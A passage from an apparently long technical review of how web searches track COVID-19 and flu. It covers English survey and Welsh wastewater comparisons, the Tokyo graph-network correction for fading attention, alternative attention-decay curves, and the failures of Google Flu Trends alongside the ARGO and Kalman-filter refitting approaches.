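| Loss of smell | 9 (3 to 13) | 0.73 (ages 35–54) |
| Shortness of breath | 12 (5 to 16) | Low in every group |

For the whole population, growth rates in searches and in the survey agreed best for sore throat, with a correlation of 0.81 (90% interval 0.69 to 0.90), and worst for shortness of breath, at 0.25 (0.09 to 0.44). Shortness of breath peaked in late December in the survey, but searches for it kept rising all winter. Many people with asthma or heart disease are short of breath without any infection, so their searches may explain part of the difference.

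Searches followed the direction of change better than the size of the waves. The two fever peaks, in late December and late January, were about equally high in the searches, but the January peak was lower in the survey. A forecaster who calibrated on December would therefore have overestimated fever in January, whereas fading attention causes underestimates.

Age probably explains much of this. In the survey, the second fever peak was relatively high among people aged 3 to 17 and 35 to 44, and the three oldest groups had no second peak. Children and adults of those ages often live together, so parents who looked up their children's fever could have raised the second peak in searches. Asplin and colleagues could weight the survey by age but not the searches, because Google does not publish searchers' ages.

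The missing age data also matter for measuring attention decay. Suppose that 30% of ill people under 45 search for their symptoms, and 10% of older ill people do. If half of the ill are under 45, 20% of all ill people search. If only a quarter are under 45 in the next wave, 15% do. The scaling factor from the first wave would then underestimate the number of ill people by 25%, although neither age group has become less likely to search.

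### Why searches trailed symptoms

The lags of 3 to 5 days for fever, sore throat and cough could be real, because people may wait a few days before they look up a symptom. The lags of 9 days for loss of smell and 12 for shortness of breath seem too long to be explained this way. Asplin and colleagues suspect that they overestimated how long symptoms last. They estimated that fever lasted at least 9 days on average in every age group, while other studies usually find 1 to 5.

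The questionnaire could have caused this. If a person developed a sore throat on Monday and a fever on Friday, it recorded both as starting on Monday. People could also report a fever that had ended as many as seven days before they answered, and some gave start dates many months in the past, which suggests chronic illness.

Overestimating how long symptoms last moves the survey curve too far back in time, so searches look later than they are. (The paper gives the opposite direction in one place, but its method implies this one.) If fevers last three days, people who have one today fell ill about a day and a half ago on average. Assuming nine days would shift the curve by four and a half days instead, placing it three days too early, which is enough to account for the whole lag for fever. The estimated incidence would also be a third of its true value, but a constant error of this kind would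 not affect the growth rates.

Other data support the dates of illness that people reported in the survey. Munro, Mellor and colleagues (2026), in *What Different Surveillance Systems Tell Us About Winter Respiratory Illness in England*, counted flu-like illness in the same survey by the week people said they fell ill. The counts rose and fell in the same weeks as in a separate study of hospital staff, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Calls to the National Health Service's telephone advice line followed the survey by up to a week. Weekly data cannot confirm or rule out a lag of three days, but they suggest that the conversion from prevalence is a more likely source of error than people's memory of when they fell ill. If searches trail symptoms by several days, they may rise and fall at about the same time as calls to the advice line.

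The study covers less than four months, nearly four years after interest in COVID-19 peaked, so it cannot show how far search propensity had fallen by then. A longer comparison may be possible because REACT-1 and the ONS survey measured infections in England while interest was falling, and Google's symptom dataset covers the same years.

### Searches and wastewater in Wales

In *Monitoring SARS-CoV-2 Using Infoveillance, National Reporting Data, and Wastewater in Wales*, Cuff, Dighe and colleagues (2023) compared web searches with reported cases and wastewater between October 2020 and October 2021, when there were two large waves. They tracked searches for "COVID symptoms", "COVID test", "COVID vaccine", "COVID rules" and "COVID lockdown". The wastewater came from ten treatment plants in South Wales, where about 71% of the Welsh population live.

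| | Correlation with reported cases | Correlation with virus in wastewater |
|---|---|---|
| "COVID symptoms" | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| "COVID test" | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| "COVID vaccine" | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Reported cases | – | 0.43 |

Searches for "COVID symptoms" followed reported cases much more closely than they followed virus levels in wastewater. Noise in the wastewater data may explain part of the gap, but public concern can also drive both searching and testing. For example, infections might hold steady at 10,000 a day while alarming news raises searches per infection from 0.10 to 0.15 and the detection rate from 30% to 45%. Daily searches would then rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and reported cases from 3,000 to 4,500. Both would rise by 50% with no change in infections, so a high correlation between them can partly reflect public concern.

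Cuff and colleagues report that searches for some phrases largely declined, while searches for "COVID test" stayed fairly steady. In their statistical model, time had its strongest effect on "COVID lockdown", which people have less reason to search for once restrictions end. After allowing for the amount of virus in wastewater, they found no significant trend for "COVID symptoms" (*P* = 0.88).

The study also tested whether the link between searches and each of the other series changed during the year. The link with reported cases changed for "COVID test", "COVID vaccine" and "COVID rules", but not significantly for "COVID symptoms". The link with wastewater showed no detectable change for any phrase (*P* = 0.98), although the paper's discussion says that it changed. The test used only 56 weeks of data and the correlation was weak, so it could easily have missed a moderate decline. The data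 also start in October 2020, after the steepest fall in public interest.

Cuff and colleagues then fitted a straight line between searches for each phrase and reported cases, and used it to predict cases up to July 2022. Over the whole period, the rank correlation with reported cases was 0.68 for predictions from "COVID symptoms", 0.71 for those from "COVID test" and 0.27 for those from wastewater. As in Tokyo, a high correlation does not show that the predicted numbers were right. Because a rising straight line keeps the weeks in the same order, the searches themselves would give the same rank correlations as the predictions. The correlation for "COVID symptoms" was weaker than the 0.81 for the first year, and the one for "COVID test" was stronger than the earlier 0.53. The low figure for wastewater may partly reflect errors in the case counts, which Cuff and colleagues suspect became less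 accurate as the pandemic went on.

### Five years in Munich

The Munich study covers a longer period, from April 2020 to April 2025. Javanmardi and colleagues compared daily searches for "corona" in Bavaria with the amount of virus in wastewater from six residential areas of the city. Between 17 June and 8 December 2020, the correlation was about 0.8 in four of the six areas, and changes in wastewater preceded changes in searches by zero to three days. In every later period the correlation was weaker in all six areas. They conclude that search interest is not a reliable complement to wastewater once a pandemic becomes routine.

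The strong early correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The virus was rarely detectable in Munich's sewage until September 2020, and then the autumn wave arrived, so almost anything that rose that autumn would have correlated with the sewage measurements. Javanmardi and colleagues also compared all six areas with the same Bavarian search series, so agreement in four of them is close to a single observation. They treat this part of their work as exploratory.

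The later weakening fits fading attention, but searches for a disease's name are a poor measure of how often ill people search. Searches for a symptom such as fever would be a better test if the researchers could separate COVID-19 from flu, which also causes fever but adds no coronavirus to the sewage.

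## Scaling searches up as attention fades

Few places run a household survey for years on end, so forecasters usually have to assume how search propensity falls and then reverse the fall by arithmetic. The simplest assumption is that *p* drops by the same percentage every day:

*p*(*t*) = *p*<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−*κ*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>,

where *t*<sub>0</sub> is the starting day, *p*<sub>0</sub> the propensity on that day and *κ* the daily rate of decline. Ill people make *p*(*t*) × *I*(*t*) searches, so multiplying their searches by e<sup>*κ*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup> leaves *p*<sub>0</sub> × *I*(*t*), the number of new infections times a constant. If the assumption holds, this removes the errors in level, growth and timing at once.

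In the invented two-wave example, *p* fell from 0.20 to 0.08. If the waves were 200 days apart, *κ* is ln(2.5) / 200, or about 0.0046 a day. The multiplier on day 200 is 2.5, which scales 2,400 searches up to 6,000. Applying the old scaling factor of 5 then gives the correct 30,000 cases.

*κ* is hard to find because it cannot be estimated from searches alone. Xue and colleagues (2022) estimated it from reported cases as part of their Social Awareness-Based Graph Neural Network (SAB-GNN), which forecasts COVID-19 in Tokyo. The city's summer 2020 wave was larger than the one before it but produced a smaller rise in symptom searches.

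### How the Tokyo network makes a forecast

The network forecasts cases in each of the 23 special wards that form the centre of Tokyo. Its inputs include how often people in each ward search for symptoms each day and how many trips people make between each pair of wards.

Searches for common words would drown out searches for rare ones, so Xue and colleagues put every word on the same scale. With *x* for the word's frequency on a given day,

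scaled value = (*x* − lowest *x*) / (highest *x* − lowest *x*).

Commuters carry infections between wards, so a graph network then combines the wards' signals to let a rise in searches in one ward raise the forecast for another. A graph is a set of points joined by links, and here the points are wards and the links are trips. In its simplest form, the network replaces each ward's signal with an average of that signal and those of the linked wards, weighted by the number of trips. Suppose a ward has a search signal of 0.2 and its neighbour has 0.6. If 70% of the ward's trips stay inside it and 30% connect it with the neighbour, the combined signal is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. A real network also multiplies the signals by weights that it adjusts during training.

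The correction for fading attention comes next. The network multiplies the signal of ward *i* on day *t* by

e<sup>*λ<sub>i</sub>*²(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>,

so *λ<sub>i</sub>*² does the job of *κ*, with a separate rate for each ward. With a rate of 0.005 a day, the multiplier is 1.3 after 60 days, 1.8 after 120 and 3.3 after 240. That last interval is roughly the time from the end of Tokyo's first wave to the peak of its third, in January 2021. A square cannot be negative, so the multiplier can never fall below 1.

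The last part is a recurrent network, which processes the corrected signals one day at a time and keeps a running summary of them. Xue and colleagues use a common type, long short-term memory (LSTM), to forecast future cases in each ward.

The rates are estimated during training rather than measured directly. At each of many steps, a computer compares the network's forecasts with the cases later reported, then adjusts every weight and every *λ* slightly to reduce the errors. A ward's final rate is the value that, together with the rest of the network, made forecasts of past cases most accurate.

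### Results with and without the multiplier

Xue and colleagues tested the multiplier with an ablation, comparing the model's forecasts with and without it. They did this for Tokyo's third wave, in the winter of 2020/21, and its fourth, in the spring of 2021, at three forecast horizons each. The multiplier reduced the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between forecast and reported cases, in five of the six settings.

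| Wave | Horizon | Error without the multiplier | Error with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 7 days | 10.75 | 8.03 | −25% |
| Fourth | 7 days | 3.32 | 3.25 | −2% |
| Fourth | 21 days | 5.03 | 5.25 | +4% |

The gain in the third wave is substantial, but the two results for the fourth wave amount to no effect, because differences of a few per cent can easily arise by chance. Neural networks start training from random weights, and different starting weights can change the error by that much.

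Five wins out of six is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the multiplier did nothing and each setting were a coin toss, there would still be an 11% chance of winning at least five. The actual chance is higher because the six settings come from only two waves in one city, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

The difference between the waves may be due to the training data available for each. A model forecasting the third wave can be trained only on the first two, which were much smaller. By the fourth wave, the data include a large recent wave with few searches per case, so a network without the multiplier may already have weights that suit the new conditions. If so, the multiplier helps most when there is little recent data, which is also when its rate is hardest to estimate.

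Simpler networks did not improve consistently when they used the raw searches. This fits the results for US flu admissions, where raw search data made forecasts worse. It also suggests that symptom searches in Tokyo needed some correction to be useful, though not necessarily an exponential one.

### Scaling with data from the future

Xue and colleagues put each word on a common scale using its minimum and maximum "across all days", which seems to include the days the network is supposed to forecast. A forecaster in December 2020 could not have known how low searches would go in May 2021, so this scaling may have made all the errors look smaller than they would have been in real use.

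Suppose a word's frequency ranges from 20 to 100 in the training period and falls to 10 in the test period. A value of 30 becomes (30 − 20) / 80 = 0.125 if the scale uses only past data, and (30 − 10) / 90 = 0.22 if it uses all days. The second figure includes information about the future, because it depends on the later low of 10. Djorno and colleagues criticise several earlier studies for a similar flaw, smoothing search data over the whole series, including periods after the forecast date. Such studies can report gains that nobody could achieve in real time.

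The leak probably affects the size of the errors more than the comparison between the two versions, because both used the same scaled searches. But the two versions may not have benefited equally. The minimum of a fading series tends to fall late, so it contains information about the decline that the multiplier is meant to correct. Repeating the test with a scale set using only the training days would be an easy way to settle this.

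### What the fitted rate includes

Training on reported cases makes the multiplier follow the ratio of reported cases to searches, *d* / *p*, so it also grows when testing finds more infections.

In England, the detection rate rose by a factor of 2.9 in the roughly 300 days between the spring of 2020 and early 2021. Even if ill people had searched equally often throughout, a network trained on English cases would have had to scale searches up at a rate of ln(2.9) / 300, or 0.0035 a day, which is 70% of the illustrative rate of 0.005.

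This does not matter for forecasting reported cases, as long as testing keeps changing at the same pace, but it does matter for estimating infections or reading the rate as a measure of public attention. When testing shrinks, as it did in many countries in 2022, the ratio of reported cases to searches can fall, and the multiplier cannot fall with it.

The rate also depends on searches by people who don't have the epidemic disease, because the multiplier enlarges every search in the signal. Suppose 500 people a day search for a cough because of ordinary colds. On day 240, a multiplier of 3.3 turns those 500 searches into 1,650, almost as many as the 2,000 in the first wave of the invented example. Subtracting each word's minimum removes part of a steady background, but not the part that rises every winter. The third wave came in winter, so some of the larger correction that seemed to apply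 to people with the disease may have come from multiplying searches about colds.

Giving each ward its own rate allows for real differences, since a ward with many older residents may lose interest at a different pace from one with many students. But each rate is then estimated from less data, and the wards range from about 67,000 residents in Chiyoda to more than 900,000 in Setagaya. The peaks of Tokyo's first two waves were about 110 days apart, so if chance makes a small ward's ratio of cases to searches 50% too high in the second wave, its estimated rate is too high by ln(1.5) / 110, or 0.0037 a day. By day 240, that error alone inflates the signal by a factor of 2.4. One common rate for the whole city, with small adjustments for each ward, would be less sensitive to chance errors.

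### When attention stops fading

Xue and colleagues acknowledge that exponential decay has no rigorous support. An exponential is convenient because it has a single unknown and its inverse is another exponential, but it never slows down or turns back up.

Ziakas and Mylonakis found that searches about COVID-19 in US states declined gradually after the initial phase, then revived briefly when Omicron arrived. If search propensity followed even a mild version of that pattern, a multiplier fitted to the decline would be far too large during the revival.

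If the propensity *p* starts at 0.20 and the fitted rate of decline is 0.005 per day, the model implies, correctly in this example, that 6% of ill people search on day 240. By day 600, early in the Omicron period for a series that began in the spring of 2020, the implied propensity is 1% and the multiplier is 20. If *p* had in fact levelled off at 6%, the estimate of infections would be six times the true number. If the new variant had raised *p* to 10%, it would be ten times the true number. The errors would have been smaller without any correction, with estimates 70% too low in the first case and 50% too low in the second.

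A multiplier that grows when it shouldn't also creates false trends. When searches are flat, a rate of 0.005 makes the corrected signal rise by 0.5% a day, so it doubles every 139 days. On day 600, the multiplier makes a burst of searches prompted by news 20 times larger, just as it does searches by ill people.

In the Tokyo network the damage may be different. The output of a standard LSTM passes through a function limited to values between −1 and 1, so an enormous input does not produce an equally enormous forecast. The forecast would more likely stick near the highest values the network produced in training. Nobody could check this against the four waves up to the spring of 2021, because none of them followed a revival of attention on the scale of Omicron.

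### Two points do not determine a curve

Researchers who study how people forget public events have proposed several other curves for the decline in attention. These formulas could replace the exponential in the correction, but most were developed for songs, accidents or celebrity deaths, so their fitted rates of decline do not carry over to epidemics.

One is a decline in two phases. Candia and colleagues (2019) studied citations of scientific papers and patents, and online attention to songs, films and biographies. They suppose that people keep such things in mind at first by talking about them and later through written and other records. Talk fades at a rate *a* and passes into records at a rate *c*, while records fade at a slower rate *b*. Solving the equations for the two stores gives

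attention(*t*) / attention(0) = [ (*a* − *b*) e<sup>−(*a* + *c*)*t*</sup> + *c* e<sup>−*bt*</sup> ] / (*a* + *c* − *b*).

The first term disappears quickly and the second slowly. The phase that depends on talk lasts about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for biographies. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, argue that dynamics over such long periods do not apply to day-to-day changes.

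They looked at daily views of English Wikipedia articles in the 300 days after earthquakes, deaths of well-known people, aviation accidents, mass murders and terrorist attacks. Most of their 8,921 events are deaths. They combine an exponential with a power law, in which attention is proportional to time raised to a negative power:

attention(*t*) = *C*<sub>1</sub> e<sup>−*βt*</sup> + *C*<sub>2</sub> *t*<sup>−*α*</sup>.

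The typical *β* was between 0.39 and 0.45 a day in every category, so the fast part halves in less than two days. The typical *α* ranged from 0.22 for deaths to 0.48 for earthquakes. The slow part becomes larger than the fast part about 10 or 11 days after the peak. With an *α* of 0.3, the slow part on day 200 is still half what it was on day 20.

Igarashi and colleagues interpret the two parts as two groups of readers, some with a passing interest and some with a lasting one. A similar division is plausible in an epidemic, between healthy people who lose interest in days and ill people whose habits change over months. If so, a researcher should subtract the fast part, which consists mostly of news-driven searches, and scale up only the slow part, instead of applying one multiplier to all searches.

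*Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) models attention to aircraft crashes as three successive exponentials, with the first change in rate after about 3 to 10 days. The speed of the decline did not depend on how many people died, so a forecaster might be able to reuse a rate from an earlier wave. But the level at which attention settled did depend on the initial attention after high-impact crashes, so the forecaster would still need to measure the long tail each time.

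These formulas fit past data about equally well but lead to very different forecasts. Igarashi and colleagues compared four of them, and in each of the five categories the median share of variation explained differed by no more than 0.05 between the best formula and the worst. The next table extrapolates four invented curves, all set so that search propensity on day 240 is 30% of its starting value, as it is with an exponential decay rate of 0.005 per day.

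| Assumed curve for search propensity | Multiplier on day 60 | Day 240 | Day 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.3 | 3.3 | 20 |
| Exponential decline to a floor of 20% | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Power law with an exponent of 0.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Exponential, with a return to 50% on day 570 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

All four curves would perfectly fit the data from one wave around day 0 and another around day 240. On day 600, though, the exponential's estimate is more than four times that of the curve with a floor and nearly nine times that of the curve with a revival. A wave on day 60 would help to tell the curves apart, because the power law falls much faster at first, but noise in real case counts would hide the difference between 1.3 and 1.5.

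Extra flexibility also makes overfitting more likely. A curve with a floor has two unknowns, and the two-phase curves have three or four. Tokyo had four waves by the spring of 2021, so a model with four unknowns could match one ratio of cases to searches per wave exactly and still have no predictive value. For a forecaster who has seen only a few waves, the best choice may be a curve that levels off, with the floor fixed in advance at a cautious value. Its errors on day 600 are much smaller than those of the pure exponential if attention levels off or returns. If attention keeps falling, the curve with a floor is too low by a factor of four, so this choice relies on interest in COVID-19 following its past pattern.

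### Starting again with each variant

The revival during Omicron suggests a curve that starts again whenever the threat looks new. For variant *k*, which arrives on day *t<sub>k</sub>*,

*p*(*t*) = *p<sub>k</sub>* × e<sup>−*κ*(*t* − *t<sub>k</sub>*)</sup>,

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the propensity just after the revival. The decline rate might carry over from one variant to the next, but the height of each revival would not. The Alpha and Delta variants of 2021 did not revive searches in this way in the US states that Ziakas and Mylonakis studied, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which variant would.

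The height is also hardest to estimate when it matters most, in the first week or two of a new wave, because there are few cases to compare with searches and many of those searches come from healthy people reading about the variant. Suppose that searches triple in a week. The data fit a tripling of infections with *p* unchanged and a 50% rise in infections with *p* doubled equally well, so the forecast depends on which value of *p* the forecaster assumes.

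A new variant can also change the symptoms, so a single reset for all search terms is wrong. Omicron caused loss of smell less often than earlier variants, so raising the assumed propensity to search by the same amount for every symptom would leave the estimate from smell searches too low, even if the forecaster had judged the public's interest correctly.

### Letting the news set the curve

A curve based on news coverage can respond to a revival in attention, which a curve based only on the date cannot anticipate. In Gozzi and colleagues' formula, earlier coverage dampens the response to today's, so predicted attention can fall during weeks of heavy reporting and recover after a pause, whereas an exponential curve cannot do both. A forecaster could divide symptom searches by the predicted attention, or use it as one of several influences on *p*.

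The model has only been fitted to about three months of data on Wikipedia readers and Reddit commenters, most of whom were not ill. Its coefficients are therefore weak evidence of how many people with a fever look it up. Someone would have to estimate that separately, using the same outside data on infections that any other correction needs.

News coverage also rises and falls with the epidemic, so correcting for attention can remove part of the real change in infections. Suppose that cases double and news coverage raises predicted attention by 50%, but each ill person searches as often as before. Searches by ill people then double, and dividing them by 1.5 makes infections appear to have risen by only a third.

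In Gozzi and colleagues' data, this problem would have differed between countries. News coverage was strongly correlated with COVID-19 cases in all four countries, but Italy was the only one where it followed domestic cases more closely than worldwide ones. In Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, a correction based on news would partly respond to outbreaks elsewhere. It would therefore be less likely to cancel out a local wave in the estimate, and more likely to lower the estimate for a place where nothing has changed.

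A gradual move to AI chatbots would reduce searches along a different curve, which depends on how quickly people adopt them. If 16% of people use a chatbot for health questions one year and 32% the next, and users cut their symptom searches by 40%, search propensity falls by about 7% over the year, or 0.0002 a day. That is much too slow to distort the forecast of one wave but enough to matter over several winters. Adoption eventually levels off, so an exponential fitted while it was accelerating would overshoot here too.

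### The same correction in one line

The multiplier does not require a neural network. With *C* for reported cases, a forecaster can fit

ln *C*(*t*) = constant + ln *S*(*t*) + *κt* + error

by ordinary regression. The term *κt* has the same effect as the Tokyo multiplier, because adding *κt* to a logarithm multiplies the original number by e<sup>*κt*</sup>. The regression also gives a margin of error for *κ*, which would show at once if two waves were too few to estimate it. Unlike the squared rate, *κ* can turn out negative, so the multiplier can shrink if people search more or tests find fewer infections.

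Flu forecasters often handle slow changes differently. Djorno and colleagues fit a straight or curved trend to each group of search terms and subtract it, or replace each value with its change since the previous one. This works well when a term slowly becomes more popular for reasons unrelated to illness. It is less suited to a fall in the propensity *p*, which shrinks the waves themselves.

Suppose two equal epidemics produce peaks of 2,000 and 1,000 searches, with almost none in between. Subtracting a downward trend raises the second peak relative to the first, but it raises the quiet weeks around the second peak by nearly the same amount. The second peak therefore still rises only about half as far above the weeks around it as the first does. Taking logarithms before removing the trend solves this, because subtracting a straight line from the logarithm multiplies the search counts by an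 exponential factor.

A parabola fitted to the logarithm of search propensity can allow for a revival of interest, but it extrapolates badly. One that falls from 100% to 30% by day 240 can turn upwards soon afterwards and reach 74% on day 600, whether or not interest has revived. Djorno and colleagues combined trend removal with grouping and smoothing, and the three together improved flu forecasts by 24% for individual states and by more nationally. The public already knows flu, which returns every winter, so that result is weak evidence about a new disease whose novelty is wearing off.

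### Whether anyone has repeated the test

By late 2026 no published study appears to have repeated the Tokyo comparison in another city or extended it to the Omicron waves. Later researchers have mostly used other methods. The overview by Velichko and Mahmoud mentions machine-learning models and models whose coefficients change over time, some of which adapt the search data as public interest shifts. It also concludes that researchers have not found a single stable way to convert search volume into disease levels.

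Ahn et al. (2024) changed the search terms instead of scaling searches up. Their model of COVID-19 cases in South Korea automatically selects relevant queries as the pandemic develops, using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with related meanings lie close together. It outperformed methods that used a fixed list of symptoms or terms chosen by hand. Unlike a multiplier, this method can adapt when people switch from one search term to another. But it doesn't estimate how likely ill people are to search, and a newly added term has no history from which to estimate how fast interest in it fades.

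## Re-estimating the link as new case data arrive

To correct search data with a decay formula, forecasters have to guess how attention will change. They can instead re-estimate the link between searches and cases as new official figures arrive. Google Flu Trends began with a fixed link, and its errors led most later researchers to re-estimate theirs.

### The errors of Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was less than six months old when swine flu reached the United States in April 2009. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) compared its estimates with records of doctor visits. At the peak of the spring wave, 2.7% of visits were for flu-like illness, but the model's estimate was 1.5%. Most of that 1.5% was the level expected at that time of year. After Olson and colleagues subtracted the expected level,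 the estimates accounted for only about 3% of the extra illness in the wave.

Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), at Google and the CDC, looked for the cause in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. They found that 48% of the model's search volume concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia. During the pandemic people searched for these much less than doctor visits would have implied in earlier seasons, while searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the visits closely. So searches per patient had fallen for the terms that counted most in the model, even though the disease was new and public attention was at its height. The doctor-visit data may have shifted too, because people with mild illness seem to have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks.

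In the larger autumn wave, the original model's estimates rose and fell at the right times but were far too low. Their correlation with doctor visits was 0.92, and their typical error was 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 before the pandemic.

Google refitted the model in September 2009, adding data from the first months of the pandemic. The new version used about 160 search terms instead of 40, and flu symptoms made up 69% of its search volume, up from 8%. It estimated an autumn peak of 7.1% of visits, close to the actual 7.7%.

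Google had planned to update the model every year but did not, because the 2009 version did well in the following seasons, according to *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues). By the first week of 2012 the model's estimate was about 65% too high. In mid-January 2013 it reached 10.56% of visits, when the CDC's figure was 4.52%. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

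Google's engineers blamed news coverage for the model's errors in the winter of 2012/13. Their filter removed bursts of searches that lasted a few days, but that winter the extra searches lasted all season. *The Parable of Google Flu* points out that the errors began well before then, and suggests that changes to the search engine are a likelier cause. From June 2011 Google suggested related searches, and from February 2012 it showed possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Google never published the model's full list of terms, so outsiders could not determine which explanation was right.

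Whatever their cause, the errors were predictable, since an estimate that was too high one week was usually too high the next. A model that used the CDC's earlier reports could have removed much of the error. *The Parable of Google Flu* reports an average error of 0.486 percentage points for Google Flu Trends, 0.311 for a model that used only older CDC figures and the time of year, and 0.232 for a model that combined the two with Google's recent errors.

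Copeland and colleagues calculated what other versions of the model would have estimated in the winter of 2012/13, and found that retraining once a year would have helped less.

| Week starting | CDC figure | Model in use | Same model, retrained on 2003–2012 | Model with a separate weight for each term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 5.26% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% |
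| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% |

Retraining removed only about two fifths of the overshoot in the worst week, because the data up to 2012 could not include that winter's surge in searches. Separate weights did better, but Google chose that method after it knew how the season had turned out.

The company adopted separate weights for the winter of 2013/14 and also damped searches that coincided with heavy news coverage. The critics reviewed the result in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014). The estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and the peak was about 30% above the CDC's. They then corrected the estimates with a formula that works for any slowly changing error. With *g* for Google's estimate and *f* for the CDC's figure,

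*f*(*t*) = *α* + *β*<sub>1</sub>*g*(*t*) + *β*<sub>2</sub>*f*(*t* − 2) + *β*<sub>3</sub>[*g*(*t* − 2) − *f*(*t* − 2)] + *β*<sub>4</sub>[*g*(*t* − 3) − *f*(*t* − 3)] + seasonal terms.

The brackets contain Google's errors two and three weeks earlier. If Google's estimates have been 2 points too high and *β*<sub>3</sub> and *β*<sub>4</sub> are negative, the formula lowers this week's estimate. The formula cut the average error from 0.211 to 0.085 percentage points. With only 30 weeks of national data, that gain could be due to chance, but the improvement across the regions was statistically significant.

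Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, announced that Google's US model for 2014/15 would also take in CDC data as the season went on. The model ran for one winter before Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it would stop maintaining the public site. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) later calculated that repeating the latest available CDC figure would have given an average error of 0.20 percentage points over the service's whole life, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends.

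### Refitting every week: ARGO

The best-known replacement is ARGO, short for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data". Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, combined an autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own past values, with 100 separate search terms:

*y*(*t*) = *μ* + *α*<sub>1</sub>*y*(*t* − 1) + … + *α*<sub>52</sub>*y*(*t* − 52) + *β*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + … + *β*<sub>100</sub>*x*<sub>100</sub>(*t*) + error.

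Here *y* is the log-odds of the CDC-reported share of visits for flu-like illness, as in the original Google formula, and *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the logarithm of the search volume for term *i*. The past 52 weeks of flu data give the model the recent level and the usual seasonal pattern. The search terms provide information about the current week, for which the CDC has no figure yet.

Including past flu values in the model reduces the error when ill people change how often they search. Suppose the weights on recent flu values add up to 0.7 and those on searches to 0.3. If ill people suddenly search half as often, an estimate from searches alone would be 50% too low. The combined model's estimate would be multiplied by 0.5<sup>0.3</sup>, or 0.81, making it 19% too low.

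Yang and colleagues refit the whole equation every week on the latest 104 weeks. This rolling window leaves them with 153 unknowns and only 104 observations, so ordinary regression would fit the past perfectly and predict badly. They therefore choose the values that minimise

sum of squared errors + *λ* × (sum of the absolute values of all *α* and *β*).

The second part is a penalty on large weights. It adds *λ* for each unit a weight moves away from zero, so a search term drops out, with a weight of exactly zero, unless including it reduces the squared errors faster than the penalty grows. This method, called the lasso, kept 14 of the 100 search terms per week on average. It often gave no weight to accidental matches such as "march vacation" and "basketball standings". Yang and colleagues chose *λ* by testing different values on held-back parts of the window.

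The test of ARGO covered March 2009 to July 2015. The table below gives the typical error (root mean square error) of three models, divided by the error from repeating the previous week's CDC figure.

| Period | ARGO | Last three weeks of flu data only | Google Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.61 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| 2009 pandemic | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 2011/12 | 0.81 | 1.05 | 3.02 |
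| 2012/13 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 4.45 |
| 2013/14 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2014/15 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

ARGO had the smallest error of the three in every period. Most of its advantage over the flu-only model must come from the searches, though its longer record of past seasons also helps. Adding Google's single combined estimate to the flu-only model lowered the error only from 0.96 to 0.91, so it mattered that ARGO weighted each search term separately. During the 2009 pandemic, however, that simpler combination beat ARGO, with an error of 0.58.

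ARGO's weekly results show how refitting can correct a model. When the pandemic began, its estimate was too low because its flu data pointed to a quiet spring. A week later, the refitted model gave more weight to searches and had largely caught up. When searches surged in the winter of 2012/13, ARGO placed the peak one week late, and Google Flu Trends placed it about four weeks late.

The test was retrospective and assumed that the CDC's figure for the previous week was always available. In practice the delay was one to three weeks, which would have made all the models that use CDC data less accurate. Yang and colleagues did find that using the CDC's first, unrevised figures hardly changed the errors.

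### Coefficients that drift

In a rolling window, the oldest week counts as much as the newest until it drops out. A model can instead assume that the link between searches and cases takes a small random step every day, called a random walk, and update its estimate of the link with each new observation. Let *k* be the logarithm of the scaling factor. Then

*k*(*t*) = *k*(*t* − 1) + random step,

ln[cases(*t*) / searches(*t*)] = *k*(*t*) + noise.

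When a new case figure arrives, the model moves its estimate part of the way towards the newly observed ratio:

new *k* = old *k* + *G* × (observed value − old *k*).

*G* lies between 0 and 1. If the scaling factor was 5, the latest data give 6, and *G* is 0.2, the new factor is 5 × (6/5)<sup>0.2</sup> = 5.19. This procedure is a Kalman filter, which calculates *G* from the size of the random steps relative to the noise. If the link typically moves by about 11% a day and the estimate from a single day's data is off by about 50%, *G* settles at 0.2. A steadier link or noisier data would make *G* smaller.

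The same idea works for a model with many search terms, each with a weight that drifts. But a hundred weights that can all change every day will fit the noise, so such a model needs few terms or tight limits on the daily changes.

Gradual updating can also make an estimate lag when an epidemic turns. Copeland and colleagues compared several models, including a Bayesian structural time series model, which lets the underlying level drift and updates it with new data. For the week of 23 December 2012, this model estimated 4.18%, while the CDC's figure was 6.07%. Four weeks later, the CDC's figure had fallen to 4.22%, but the model's estimate had risen to 6.27%. The surge in searches that winter probably explains part of the late overshoot.

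### How far refitting lags behind a steady decline

Refitting uses past data, so it measures what a search used to mean. If search propensity falls at a rate *κ* per day and the data behind the scaling factor are *A* days old on average,

estimate / true cases = e<sup>−*κA*</sup>.

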